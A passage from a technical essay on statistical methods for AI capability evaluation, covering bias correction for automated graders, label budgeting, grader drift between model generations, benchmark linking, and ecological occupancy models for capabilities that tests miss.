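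If the bounds are all we know about a grader that passes 42% of outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%, and a million more automated grades would not narrow that range. Shen and colleagues therefore combine the bounds with the labels through constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, q1 and q0 within the bounds that make all the observed counts most probable. Without the bounds, this method gives almost the same answer as PPI++.

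In the example the bounds change nothing, because the best-fitting sensitivity (90%) and specificity (79%) already lie inside them. They matter when there are few labels and the unlabelled results would otherwise pull the estimated error rates to implausible values. The bounds introduce some bias whenever the true error rates fall outside them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as having 10% more labels would. A version with separate bounds for outputs the grader was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

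Some decisions need only a yes or no, such as whether a rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the grader's score, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Suppose a developer wants to show, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 40% of the outputs in the example are successes. A true rate of 40% corresponds to a score of 48%. After the allowance for uncertainty, the score has to be below about 41.5%, so the system narrowly fails with its score of 42%. If the error rates were known exactly, the limit would be about 45% and the system would pass. It would also pass if the developer used only the 100 expert labels.

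Feng and colleagues call the difference between known and estimated error rates the "oracle gap", and they found a large gap in every practical method they tested. They acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference detect safe systems more often than their own test does. But their test gives explicit error rates, so a developer can see whether a grader's mistakes are mostly missed successes or false ones.

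### How many expert labels a grader can replace

The help that a grader can give depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and the expert labels. It is 0 for a useless grader, 1 for a perfect one and 0.43 in the example. With the best λ, n labels among T graded outputs are worth

1/(ρ²/T + (1 − ρ²)/n)

expert labels. For 100 labels and 1,100 outputs this gives 163. Doubling the outputs to 2,200 raises it only to 168, and no number of outputs can raise it above n/(1 − ρ²), which is 174.

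*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a rule for planning a study based on the relationship. Matching the precision of n* expert labels alone takes at least n*(1 − ρ²) expert labels, however many outputs the grader marks. If the target is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the minimum is 60, and 65 are enough with 2,000 graded outputs. For the grader in the example, reducing the standard error to 2.3 points would take at least 230 expert labels, compared with 400 without the grader.

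Reducing the number of expert labels much further requires a much more accurate predictor. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of galaxies that are spiral from 1.36 million telescope images. Their image classifier was very accurate, and they obtained far narrower confidence intervals than the labels alone would give. Evaluators of the newest AI models should expect a smaller improvement. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

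The argument is simplest for questions with two possible answers, where the grader marks the system by comparing the system's answer with its own. Its mark is wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong, so a grader no more accurate than the system makes at least as many wrong marks as the system gives wrong answers. Both totals include the wrong answers that the grader passes. The remaining wrong marks are correct answers that it fails, and these must be at least as numerous as the remaining wrong answers, which it also fails. At most half of its "fail" marks are therefore right.

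That is enough to limit ρ², which is the product of two differences. The first is J, which cannot exceed 1. The second is how much more likely an output is to be a true failure if the grader fails it than if the grader passes it, and here that difference cannot exceed one half. So ρ² is at most one half, and n labels are worth at most 2n. This assumes only that the grader does no worse than chance.

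The argument also works with successes and failures swapped, so the limit applies to any grader that agrees with the experts no more often than always giving the more common verdict would. This matters when dangerous outputs are rare. If 3% of outputs are harmful, always answering "harmless" is right 97% of the time. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right only 95% of the time, and its ρ² is 0.33, so it can increase the value of the expert labels by at most half.

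The limit also applies to METR's comparison of unit tests with maintainers' reviews. Across its five models combined, the tests passed about 58% of the patches and the maintainers accepted about 23%, all of which had also passed the tests. The tests therefore agreed with the maintainers about 65% of the time, whereas rejecting every patch would have agreed 77% of the time. With a ρ² of about 0.22, even unlimited test runs would help only as much as about 28% more reviews. The limit doesn't apply to the grader in the worked example, because it agrees with the experts on 83% of outputs and always answering "failure" would agree on 70%. But its correlation with the experts' labels is still too weak for it to help as much as doubling the number of labels.

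Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The theorem applies only to random samples of labels and unbiased estimates, so constrained maximum likelihood can do slightly better by accepting some bias. A somewhat weaker form holds for graders that give a continuous score. The grader's accuracy in the theorem is its accuracy at marking, which is compared with the system's success at the task, so a grader with an answer key may mark well even if it could not do the task itself.

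High agreement with experts, which developers often cite as evidence that a grader is good enough, does not rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of 83% is compatible with a bias of up to 17 points in either direction. Agreement also does not determine how many expert labels the grader can save, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the savings should calculate ρ².

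### Dividing a fixed budget

The same formula shows how to spend a fixed sum. Let c be the cost of producing one output and grading it automatically, and e the cost of one expert label. Precision is greatest when

n/T = √[(1 − ρ²)c / (ρ²e)].

If c is $0.50 and e is $50, the design in the worked example costs $5,550. The best split of that budget under the formula is about 102 labels and 880 outputs, which is equivalent to 164 expert labels, so the original design was already close to the best. Spending the whole budget on outputs that experts label would buy about 110. Because of the square root, the best number of outputs per label changes slowly with prices. If automated results became four times cheaper, it would only double.

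A better grader only slightly reduces the number of expert labels worth buying. If ρ² were 0.8, the best use of the same budget would be about 93 labels and 1,850 outputs, with over 80% of the money still going to experts. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 385 labels alone. Once there are several outputs for each label, improving the grader increases precision far more than producing more outputs. If outputs are expensive, as they can be when an agent works for hours on each task, there may be no reason to produce unlabelled ones. For the grader in the example, this happens once an output costs about three quarters as much as a label.

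Graders are usually more reliable on some kinds of output than on others, and experts can concentrate on the kinds where the grader is weak. When the kinds have similar variances, the best share of outputs to label in each is proportional to √(1 − ρ²). Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 expert labels used alone. The best plan takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 for an even allocation. Even with a much larger contrast between the groups, Kim finds a reduction of no more than 12.9%. A bad allocation makes a bigger difference. Labeling 150 outputs in the first group and 45 in the second takes 195 labels to reach the same precision.

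All these plans require a value of ρ² before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few labels. For example, an evaluator who expected a ρ² of 0.7 might collect 65 labels and 2,000 graded outputs to get the precision of 200 labels. With the grader in the worked example, the result would be only as precise as one from about 110 labels.

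## When the grader's errors change between model generations

A calibration set of 100 expert labels corrects the scores of one system at one date. A trend needs a corrected figure for every model in the series, and fresh labels for each model are expensive. Evaluators can measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen estimator if, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes, the grader's verdict depends only on whether an output is really a success. But the verdict may also depend on which model wrote the output, and correcting with an old calibration can then be worse than not correcting at all.

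### A rise that looks like a fall

In the invented example used so far, the model has a true rate of 30%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Suppose that the model's successor has a true rate of 35% but writes answers that the same grader marks differently, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85. The expected scores are

old model: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.41

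new model: 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.34.

| | Old model | New model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| Raw score | 41% | 34% | −7 |
| Corrected with the old calibration | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Corrected with a separate calibration for each model | 30% | 35% | +5 |

Reusing the old calibration for the new model gives a less accurate estimate of the trend than the raw scores do. When two models share a calibration, the specificity cancels out of the difference between them, so the corrected change is the raw change divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). J is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, so a shared calibration always enlarges the raw change and never reverses its direction. More automated results would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

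Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If θ is the new model's true rate, and Δq1 and Δq0 are the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the old model to the new one, then

bias = [θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0] / J of the old calibration.

In the example this is [0.35 × (−0.20) − 0.65 × 0.05]/0.70, or −15 points, which lowers the estimate from 35% to 20%. Because of the weights in the formula, changes in specificity matter most when successes are rare. If 3% of outputs are dangerous and specificity falls by only 2 points, a reused calibration with a J of 0.70 gives an estimate of nearly 6%.

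A fresh calibration gives the right figure on average, but any single estimate may be imprecise. With 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled outputs for each model, the PPI++ estimates have standard errors of 3.6 and 4.1 points. The estimated rise therefore has a standard error of 5.4 points, and the true rise could easily be zero. Reducing that standard error to 2.5 points would take about 470 labels per model and proportionally more unlabelled outputs.

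### Why the errors change

Even if a grader stays the same, it can agree less with human evaluation as the cases it marks change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Unfamiliar ways of reasoning are one possible cause. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), leading models marked real students' mathematics much less accurately than human graders using the same marking scheme. In 26 of the errors the study classified (about 41%), the model misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for logic that was not there.

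Harder problems also require a better grader. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, revised a mathematics benchmark and compared its original grader with the newer GPT-5 mini. Where the two disagreed, expert reviewers found the original grader wrong 96.4% of the time. Its mistakes hid real differences between models well before scores neared the maximum. Training a model against a similar grader can also lower specificity, because the model may learn to produce features that earn a pass without making the answer correct.

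Recalibrating the grader does not correct for leaked questions. If a model saw the answers in training, experts would also mark its outputs as correct, so the grader has made no error. The true rate on the test rises, but the capability the test is meant to measure may not. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one model family had passed 80% on nearly every reasoning benchmark released before 2025, and raises the possibility that prior exposure explains part of the gain.

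Scores can be inflated even if the questions stay secret, because developers learn from the results. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated a developer who submits thousands of random combinations of two language models to a hidden test and uses the feedback to build a final entry. When the developer received separate feedback for each of several tasks, the gap between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones reached 5 to 12 points in the worst tenth of trials, depending on the benchmark. This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. They cite reassuring evidence from image recognition, where fresh test data shifted absolute scores but largely preserved the relative progress of models.

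Near the top of the scale, even a small change in the grader can hide a trend. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. With the old grader in the example, a rise in the true rate from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the failures but raises the score only from 86.5% to 89.3%. A 3-point fall in sensitivity would cancel the rise in the score. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. *SimGuide* (2026) made the same five comparisons between ways of describing a user to a planning agent with each of three models. The benchmark detected a difference in all five with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

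### Sharing one calibration between two models

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points, with a grader that is equally accurate on successes and failures. One set of simulations varied the grader's J on the first model and kept its J on the second 0.05 higher. Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. The other set held J at 0.3 on the first model and raised it on the second. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores and its intervals were less reliable. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to the intended coverage throughout. These simulations are a mild test because sensitivity and specificity change in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel in the bias formula.

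Fiedler then used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key supplies the true labels. The two models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A grader saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled set. The shared calibration used labels for Qwen alone, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma the new one, while PPI++ split the same number of labels between the two. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the grader. Differences are Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

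| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw scores | Shared calibration | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The grader, Mistral Large, had rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's. The second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also gave an estimate with the wrong sign, −22 points. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for the two models avoided a confident error, but with Mistral Large as the grader the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

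In biology, PPI++ gave the right direction for the difference but overstated its size. Fiedler tried it with two graders and two sizes of labelled set, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and by chance these seem to have been easier for Gemma and harder for Qwen than the other questions.

These are two small models from different companies, and the grader had an unusually hard task because it was not given the final answer. The results show that error rates can differ greatly between models, but not how much they usually change from one generation to the next.

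Fiedler proposes the difference in J between models, ΔJ, as a warning sign. In biology, ΔJ was clearly below zero, at −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13). In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the shared calibration still gave a confidently wrong answer. Fiedler therefore treats a small ΔJ as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

ΔJ can also miss a serious change in a grader's errors. If a grader becomes more lenient, so that sensitivity rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 10, J stays the same, but an old calibration with a J of 0.70 overstates the true rate by 14 points. Similarly, in engineering, specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma and sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The difference in specificity was statistically clear, but the interval for ΔJ included zero. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

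Small samples weaken the warning further. In the worked example, J falls from 0.70 to 0.55, but with 100 labels per model the standard error of that fall is about 0.12, so an evaluator would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding it significant. Comparing the grader's bias on the two labelled sets is more sensitive here. The grader goes from scoring 11 points too high to 1 point too low, and an evaluator would have about a one-in-two chance of detecting that change with 100 labels per model and a four-in-five chance with 200.

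### When the grader itself changes

The grader is often a commercial AI model, and its developer may update it without notice. A fall in scores could then come from a change in either the grader or the system it marks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with a fixed set of old outputs that people have already labelled. The current grader marks some of these outputs again at regular intervals. The outputs and human labels stay the same, so only a change in the grader can shift the results.

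Li's method treats each repeated mark as a bet against the hypothesis that the grader is unchanged, and raises an alarm once the accumulated winnings pass a threshold. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, here 10%, however often someone checks the results. Repeating an ordinary significance test does not limit false alarms in this way. When Li ran one after every new mark, it gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

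In a test using a real version change between two of Google's Gemini models, average marks moved by at most about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 labelled outputs and one repeated mark for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled outputs and one repeated mark for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

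Even when Li's check finds no problem, the old calibration may not fit a new model. The grader in the worked example never changes, so re-grading old outputs would reveal nothing wrong even as the trend reversed. The check also relies on the human standard staying the same. If experts change their views of what makes a good answer, the old outputs need new labels.

### Linking successive versions of a test

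When developers replace leaked or saturated questions with new, usually harder ones, scores on the old and new versions of the test are not comparable. Educational testing has long dealt with this by linking, which uses something the two versions share to put them on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the link can be a group of test-takers who have taken both versions. This is rarely practical with people but easy with AI models, as long as the old models remain available.

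Suppose an old model scores 70% on the old version of a test and 50% on the new one. Its log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so the new version is harder by 0.85. If a new model scores 65% on the new version, its log-odds there are 0.62. Adding 0.85 gives 1.47, which corresponds to 81% on the old version. Testing several models on both versions gives a more reliable estimate of the difference in difficulty, because a single model may be unusually weak on the new questions. If no model has taken both versions but they share some questions, the scores on the shared questions show how much better the new model is, and its score on the other questions then shows how hard those are.

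Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)]),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set one benchmark's difficulty to zero. If two groups of benchmarks had no model in common, each group could shift separately and the scores would give no comparison between them. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

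Linking adjusts for the difficulty of questions but assumes the scores are correct. In the worked example, it would put the scores of 41% and 34% on a common scale and still show a fall. Linking can also add error if the shared questions have leaked. Suppose the new questions are as hard as the old ones, but a model scores 70% on the new questions and 90% on the shared ones because those have leaked. Linking then makes the new questions look much harder than they are, and a later model's score of 80% on them is converted to 94% on the old version. Models trained before either version appeared provide a more reliable link.

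Saturation also limits linking, because we can't tell how much harder the new questions are from a model that answers every old one correctly. Ho and colleagues note the opposite problem with the newest benchmarks: few models do well on them, and their estimated difficulty is probably too high. Their single scale can also miss changes in particular skills. For example, Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A danger confined to virology could likewise grow faster than general capability.

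When no harder test is ready, evaluators may still learn from how models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses records of models' work on easier tasks, with earlier models as reference points, to predict results on harder ones. Hiding the models' reasoning made the prediction error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Evaluators still have to check these predictions against harder tasks.

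### When to do expert studies

For a trend that follows a straight line, the most useful expert studies are far apart. If two studies each have a standard error s and cover models released d years apart, the standard error of the yearly change is

√2 × s / d.

With 100 expert labels and a true rate near 30%, s is 4.6 points. Two studies of models released six months apart would estimate the yearly change with a standard error of 13 points. If the models were released two years apart, the standard error would be 3.2 points. To reach the same precision over six months, each study would need 16 times as many labels.

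Two studies cannot show whether the trend changed pace between them, however. A rate that goes from 20% to 40% in two years may have risen steadily, or it may have stayed at 20% for a year and then doubled. A third study at the midpoint can distinguish these cases, but it does not make the slope estimate more precise. With 300 labels, the slope's standard error is 2.6 percentage points a year if 150 are used at each end, and 3.2 if 100 are used at each of three dates. Even three studies measure a change of pace poorly. The middle result's distance from a straight line between the other two has a standard error of 5.6 points, so a 10-point departure would be less than two standard errors.

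Changes in a trend's slope are hard to identify even in long automated series. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only to flag changes for further study.

Experts can assess old and new models in the same study, because the trend depends on the models' release dates. METR did this when maintainers reviewed patches from five models released over more than a year. Using a single study avoids a wait between assessments and keeps a change in the experts' standards from looking like a change in the models. It requires either continued access to the old models or a saved random sample of their outputs, and storing outputs costs very little.

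Evaluators should fix some study dates in advance. If they call in experts only after a surprising jump in the automated score, they will never check the periods without one, and could miss cases like the worked example, where the score falls while the risk rises. Extra studies are most valuable when the bias is likely to have changed, for instance after a new training method, a new grader or a new version of the test.

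Human trials need to be spaced further apart or have much larger samples. A second biology trial as precise as the one by Hong and colleagues would show a statistically significant change only if its ratio of success rates differed from the first trial's by more than a factor of five. Trials about every six months, as METR proposes, would therefore reveal little about the trend at first, unless higher success rates made the later trials more precise.

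### The cost of recalibrating at each release

At the illustrative price of $50 a label, 200 expert labels for a new model cost $10,000, compared with $1.9 million for the biology trial. A sensible plan is therefore to label a random sample of outputs at every major release and run full trials much less often.

Fiedler's results suggest that separate labels are worth collecting even when the total number is fixed. PPI++ used no more labels than the shared calibration and gave more accurate estimates in all four subjects with Mistral Large as the grader, and in three of the four with the other grader. Reusing a calibration also saves less than it seems to, because an evaluator needs labels from the new model to check whether the old error rates still hold. If earlier comparisons have shown that the rates are stable for a particular grader and family of models, a minor update may not need a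 full new sample, but there is much less reason to assume the rates still hold after a major release.

Evaluators can also respond to drift by rewriting the grader's instructions. *PromptOps* reports that repeated rewriting can restore agreement with people, although the best timing depends on the grader and the cost. Adjusting the grader's marks is less dependable. When *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) rescaled graders' marks to match human ones, the rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. Evaluators still need fresh human labels to check whether either change has worked.

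A fixed grader also tends to save fewer labels as models improve. In the worked example, combining 100 labels with the automated results gives the same precision as 163 labels alone for the old model, but only 138 for the new one. Dorner and colleagues also proved that once the model is at least as capable as the grader, automated grading can at most halve the number of labels needed. Replacing the grader with a better one requires no new human work on past models, because the new grader can mark the stored, labelled outputs again, which provides a new calibration for every model in the series.

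## Capabilities that are present but not detected

The corrections described so far apply to outputs that a system has produced. They cannot help if the system can do something dangerous but does not do it during the test, because even a perfect grader would record a failure. This can happen if the testers use the wrong prompt, allow too little time or leave out a tool that the system needs. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey animals by sound, because they can miss a toad that is in the pond but stays silent.

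### Estimating how often tests miss

Ecologists usually account for missed detections with the occupancy model, which MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (2002). A species is present at a site with probability ψ, and surveyors detect it with probability p on each visit to an occupied site. For an AI system, a site corresponds to a capability on a list, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, and a visit corresponds to one independent attempt by testers to bring out that capability. The AI examples below are invented.

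If p is 0.2, five tests will all miss a capability that the system has with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. After T tests without a success, the probability that the capability is present is

ψ(1 − p)^T / [ψ(1 − p)^T + 1 − ψ].

Suppose a model that has a capability would succeed in 20% of independent attempts to elicit it. A tester who began with a 50% probability that the model had the capability should still put it at about 25% after five failures. Getting below 5% would take 14 failures in a row, or five if the success rate were 50%.

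The calculation requires a value for p, which repeated tests can supply. If testers bring out a capability in the second and fourth of five tests, the system presumably had it all along, so the other three tests were misses. The probability of that record is

ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p).

A record of five failures can arise in two ways, so its probability is

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ).

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the capabilities on the list, and the estimates of ψ and p are the values that maximize it.

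MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to records from 29 wetlands in Maryland, which volunteers had visited an average of about nine times each. The volunteers had heard American toads at 10 wetlands, or 34%. The model estimated that toads were present at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. For spring peepers, a loud and common frog, the correction raised the figure only from 83% to 85%.

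MacKenzie and colleagues also simulated surveys of 20 to 60 sites, about as many as a list of dangerous capabilities might have. The estimates of ψ were reasonably accurate if p was at least 0.3 with five or more visits, or at least 0.5 with two. At lower values of p, the estimate of ψ sometimes reached 1, because a few scattered detections are consistent with a species that is present at every site but almost never seen.

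Low detection probabilities are common in ecology. *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology* reviewed published studies, some of which estimated the probability of detection in a single survey. Among those, the median of each study's lowest estimate was 0.29, and the median of each study's highest was 0.71. These studies may not be typical, because researchers who expect to miss animals are more likely to estimate detection probability.

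### Better testing can look like rising danger

Suppose that a system has 60% of the capabilities on a list and that testers try five times to bring out each one. If better tools raise p from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of capabilities they find doubles from 25% to 50%, although the system has not changed. The same 25% could also come from good tests of a system with half as many capabilities:

| Share present (ψ) | Detection probability (p) | Share found in five tests | Average successes per capability found |
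|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.8 |

The first and third rows differ only in the last column. With weak tests, most of the capabilities testers find will have appeared in only one of five attempts, which suggests that many others never appeared. A report that gives only the number of capabilities found leaves out this information. Evaluators should therefore publish the result of every attempt, including the failures.

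Missed detections can also make a capability seem to appear or disappear between one AI model and the next when both models have it. If p is 0.2, there is a 22% chance that five tests of each model will miss the capability in the first and find it in the second, making it look new. It is equally likely to look as if it has disappeared. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the occupancy model to changes over time, with separate probabilities that a species arrives at an empty site and that it vanishes from an occupied one. Ignoring missed detections biases the estimates of both probabilities.

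The detection probability p can vary with test conditions. In MacKenzie and colleagues' model, the log-odds of p can depend on the weather. For an AI system, they could depend on the time allowed, the tools supplied and the testers' experience. Estimating these effects requires test conditions that overlap between models. If every new model is tested with better tools than the last, the data cannot show whether the tools or the model produced the extra detections. Running the new tests on an old model separates the two effects. If those tests reveal a capability that earlier testers missed, the old model already had it, so finding it in the new model is not evidence of growth.

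### Allowing for false alarms

The basic occupancy model assumes that nobody records a species that is absent. AI tests do produce false alarms, because a system may have seen the answer in training, guessed correctly or fooled the grader. Repeating the tests produces more of them. Suppose a system has 30% of the capabilities on a list, and an automated test gives a positive result 60% of the time when a capability is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. After three tests of each capability, 47% of the list will have at least one positive result. After ten tests, 76% will.

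Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez (2025), in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, found the same effect in simulated wildlife surveys based on a study of lynx in France. The species occupied 80% of the sites, and the identification step falsely reported it on 30% of the occasions when the sensor had not detected it. With 36 visits per site, the basic model's estimate of occupancy averaged 100%.

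One solution is to combine a cheap method that may miss a species or report one falsely with an expensive method that may miss a species but never reports one falsely. Miller, Nichols and colleagues tested models of this type on three species of frogs in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (2011). Allowing for misidentification improved the fit for two species and could change the estimated occupancy substantially. *Modeling false positive detections in species occurrence data under different study designs* (Chambert, Miller and Nichols, 2015) covers the case of two separate detection methods, and its appendix *Modeling of the Multiple Detection Methods Design* gives the likelihood.

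In an AI evaluation, the cheap method could be an automated test and the costly one an attempt by experts who confirm any success by hand. Let p11 be the chance of a positive automated result when the capability is present, p10 the chance when it is absent, and r the chance that the experts confirm a capability that is present. If a capability has y positive results in T automated tests and w confirmations in S expert attempts, its contribution to the likelihood is

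ψ × p11^y (1 − p11)^(T−y) × r^w (1 − r)^(S−w)
+ (1 − ψ) × p10^y (1 − p10)^(T−y) × I(w = 0).

The last term, I(w = 0), equals 1 if the experts never confirmed the capability and 0 if they did. A single confirmation therefore removes the second line and establishes that the capability is present.

This term also makes the parameters identifiable, meaning that different values of them predict different data. Without expert attempts, a list with 30% of its capabilities present, a p11 of 0.6 and a p10 of 0.1 would produce the same pattern of results as one with 70% present, a p11 of 0.1 and a p10 of 0.6. Expert confirmations distinguish these cases because the automated results for confirmed capabilities show what p11 is. The remaining results are then enough to estimate the other parameters, provided that each capability has at least three automated tests and p11 differs from p10.

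Suppose a capability has one positive result in three automated tests, and an expert attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding if the capability is present (r = 0.7). The basic occupancy model would treat the capability as certainly present, but a model that allows for false alarms gives a probability of 34%. One failed expert attempt lowers this to 13%, and a success raises it to 100%. Experts do not have to test every capability, because the likelihood can leave out attempts they did not make. *Designing occupancy studies when false-positive detections occur* (2016) describes the resulting choice between covering more sites and visiting each site more often or with a better method.

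If the experts confirm nothing, the mirror image remains possible, and the analyst needs an assumption to rule it out. A mild assumption is that a positive result is more likely when the capability is present than when it is absent. *False Positives, False Negatives, and the Detection-Only Problem* (Abubakari, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) puts this assumption into a prior distribution for records that include sightings but not unsuccessful searches. Public reports of dangerous AI outputs are often like this, since people seldom report failed attempts.

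In the automatic-sensor surveys that Monchy and colleagues consider, a camera has to photograph the animal, and then software has to recognise it. Similarly, an AI system has to show a capability before the grader can recognise it. Repeated results alone cannot separate these two steps. In Monchy and colleagues' simulations, even 36 visits left the estimated detection probability about 0.17 too high and the estimated recognition probability about 0.15 too low. Fixing either probability removed the bias in the other. For AI tests, a calibration set can provide the grader's sensitivity, so the remaining misses can be attributed to failures to bring out the capability.

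*Performance of species occurrence estimators when basic assumptions are not met* (2015) used field data for which the true occupancy was known. Low rates of misidentification and differences in detectability between sites both severely affected estimates that ignored them.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI systems

The occupancy model also assumes that nothing appears or disappears during the survey. An AI model meets this condition better than a pond does, as long as the developer does not update it between tests.

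Lack of independence between tests is a bigger problem. If a prompt fails because it leaves out a necessary instruction, running it a hundred times will produce a hundred failures but hardly more information than the first few runs. To count as a new test in the model, a test must use a new approach, ideally from people who did not design the previous one.

The detection probability also differs between capabilities. Suppose that a team's methods find half of a system's capabilities 40% of the time and can never find the other half. The average p is 0.2, as in the first example, but five tests now miss 54% of the capabilities that are present instead of 33%. If five tests fail to find a capability, a starting probability of 50% that it is present falls to 35%, and no number of further tests by this team can bring it below 33%. The occupancy model cannot be used to detect this problem, because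 a system with 60% of the capabilities on the list would produce the same results as a system with 30% and a team that finds each of them 40% of the time.

The effort testers put in also changes p. AISI found that extra work on the software around a model raised its cyber score. The difference between what a test brings out and what a more determined user could bring out is called an elicitation gap. This gap can widen if new models benefit more from long working times and good tools than old ones did, or narrow if testers improve faster than the models do. Either change would distort the trend.

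Ecologists have disagreed about how useful the occupancy correction is under such conditions. In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) fitted occupancy models to sightings of two small bird species. In each survey, researchers visited 55 woodland patches twice. For the rarer species, estimated occupancy swung between 0 and 1 from one survey to another. In simulations where every assumption held, about 5% of samples produced at least one fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1, and this rose to nearly half when the species was scarce.

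Welsh and colleagues' main objection is that a surveyor is more likely to see a bird in a patch with many birds than in a patch with one, so the probability of detection, p, depends on a number the surveyor does not know. They found that this could leave the corrected estimates about as biased as the uncorrected ones. The equivalent for AI is the strength of a capability. A system that can do something reliably will show it in most tests, while one that succeeds once in fifty attempts will usually seem unable to do it.

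Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, replied that the two biases are this similar only when detectability varies extremely. In the simulation behind the objection, more than a fifth of the occupied sites in some categories had a detection probability below 0.05, while at other sites a sighting was almost certain. With less extreme variation, the correction removed much of the bias. They also showed that, with two visits per site, the uncorrected estimates could be nearly the same for a species present at 40% of sites and one present at 80%.

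The correction can increase error in small samples. In one scenario with 55 sites and two visits, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues found that the corrected estimate had 2.8 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected one. With five visits, the two errors were almost equal. They prefer a wide interval that honestly reflects insufficient data to a precise figure that may be wrong by an unknown amount.

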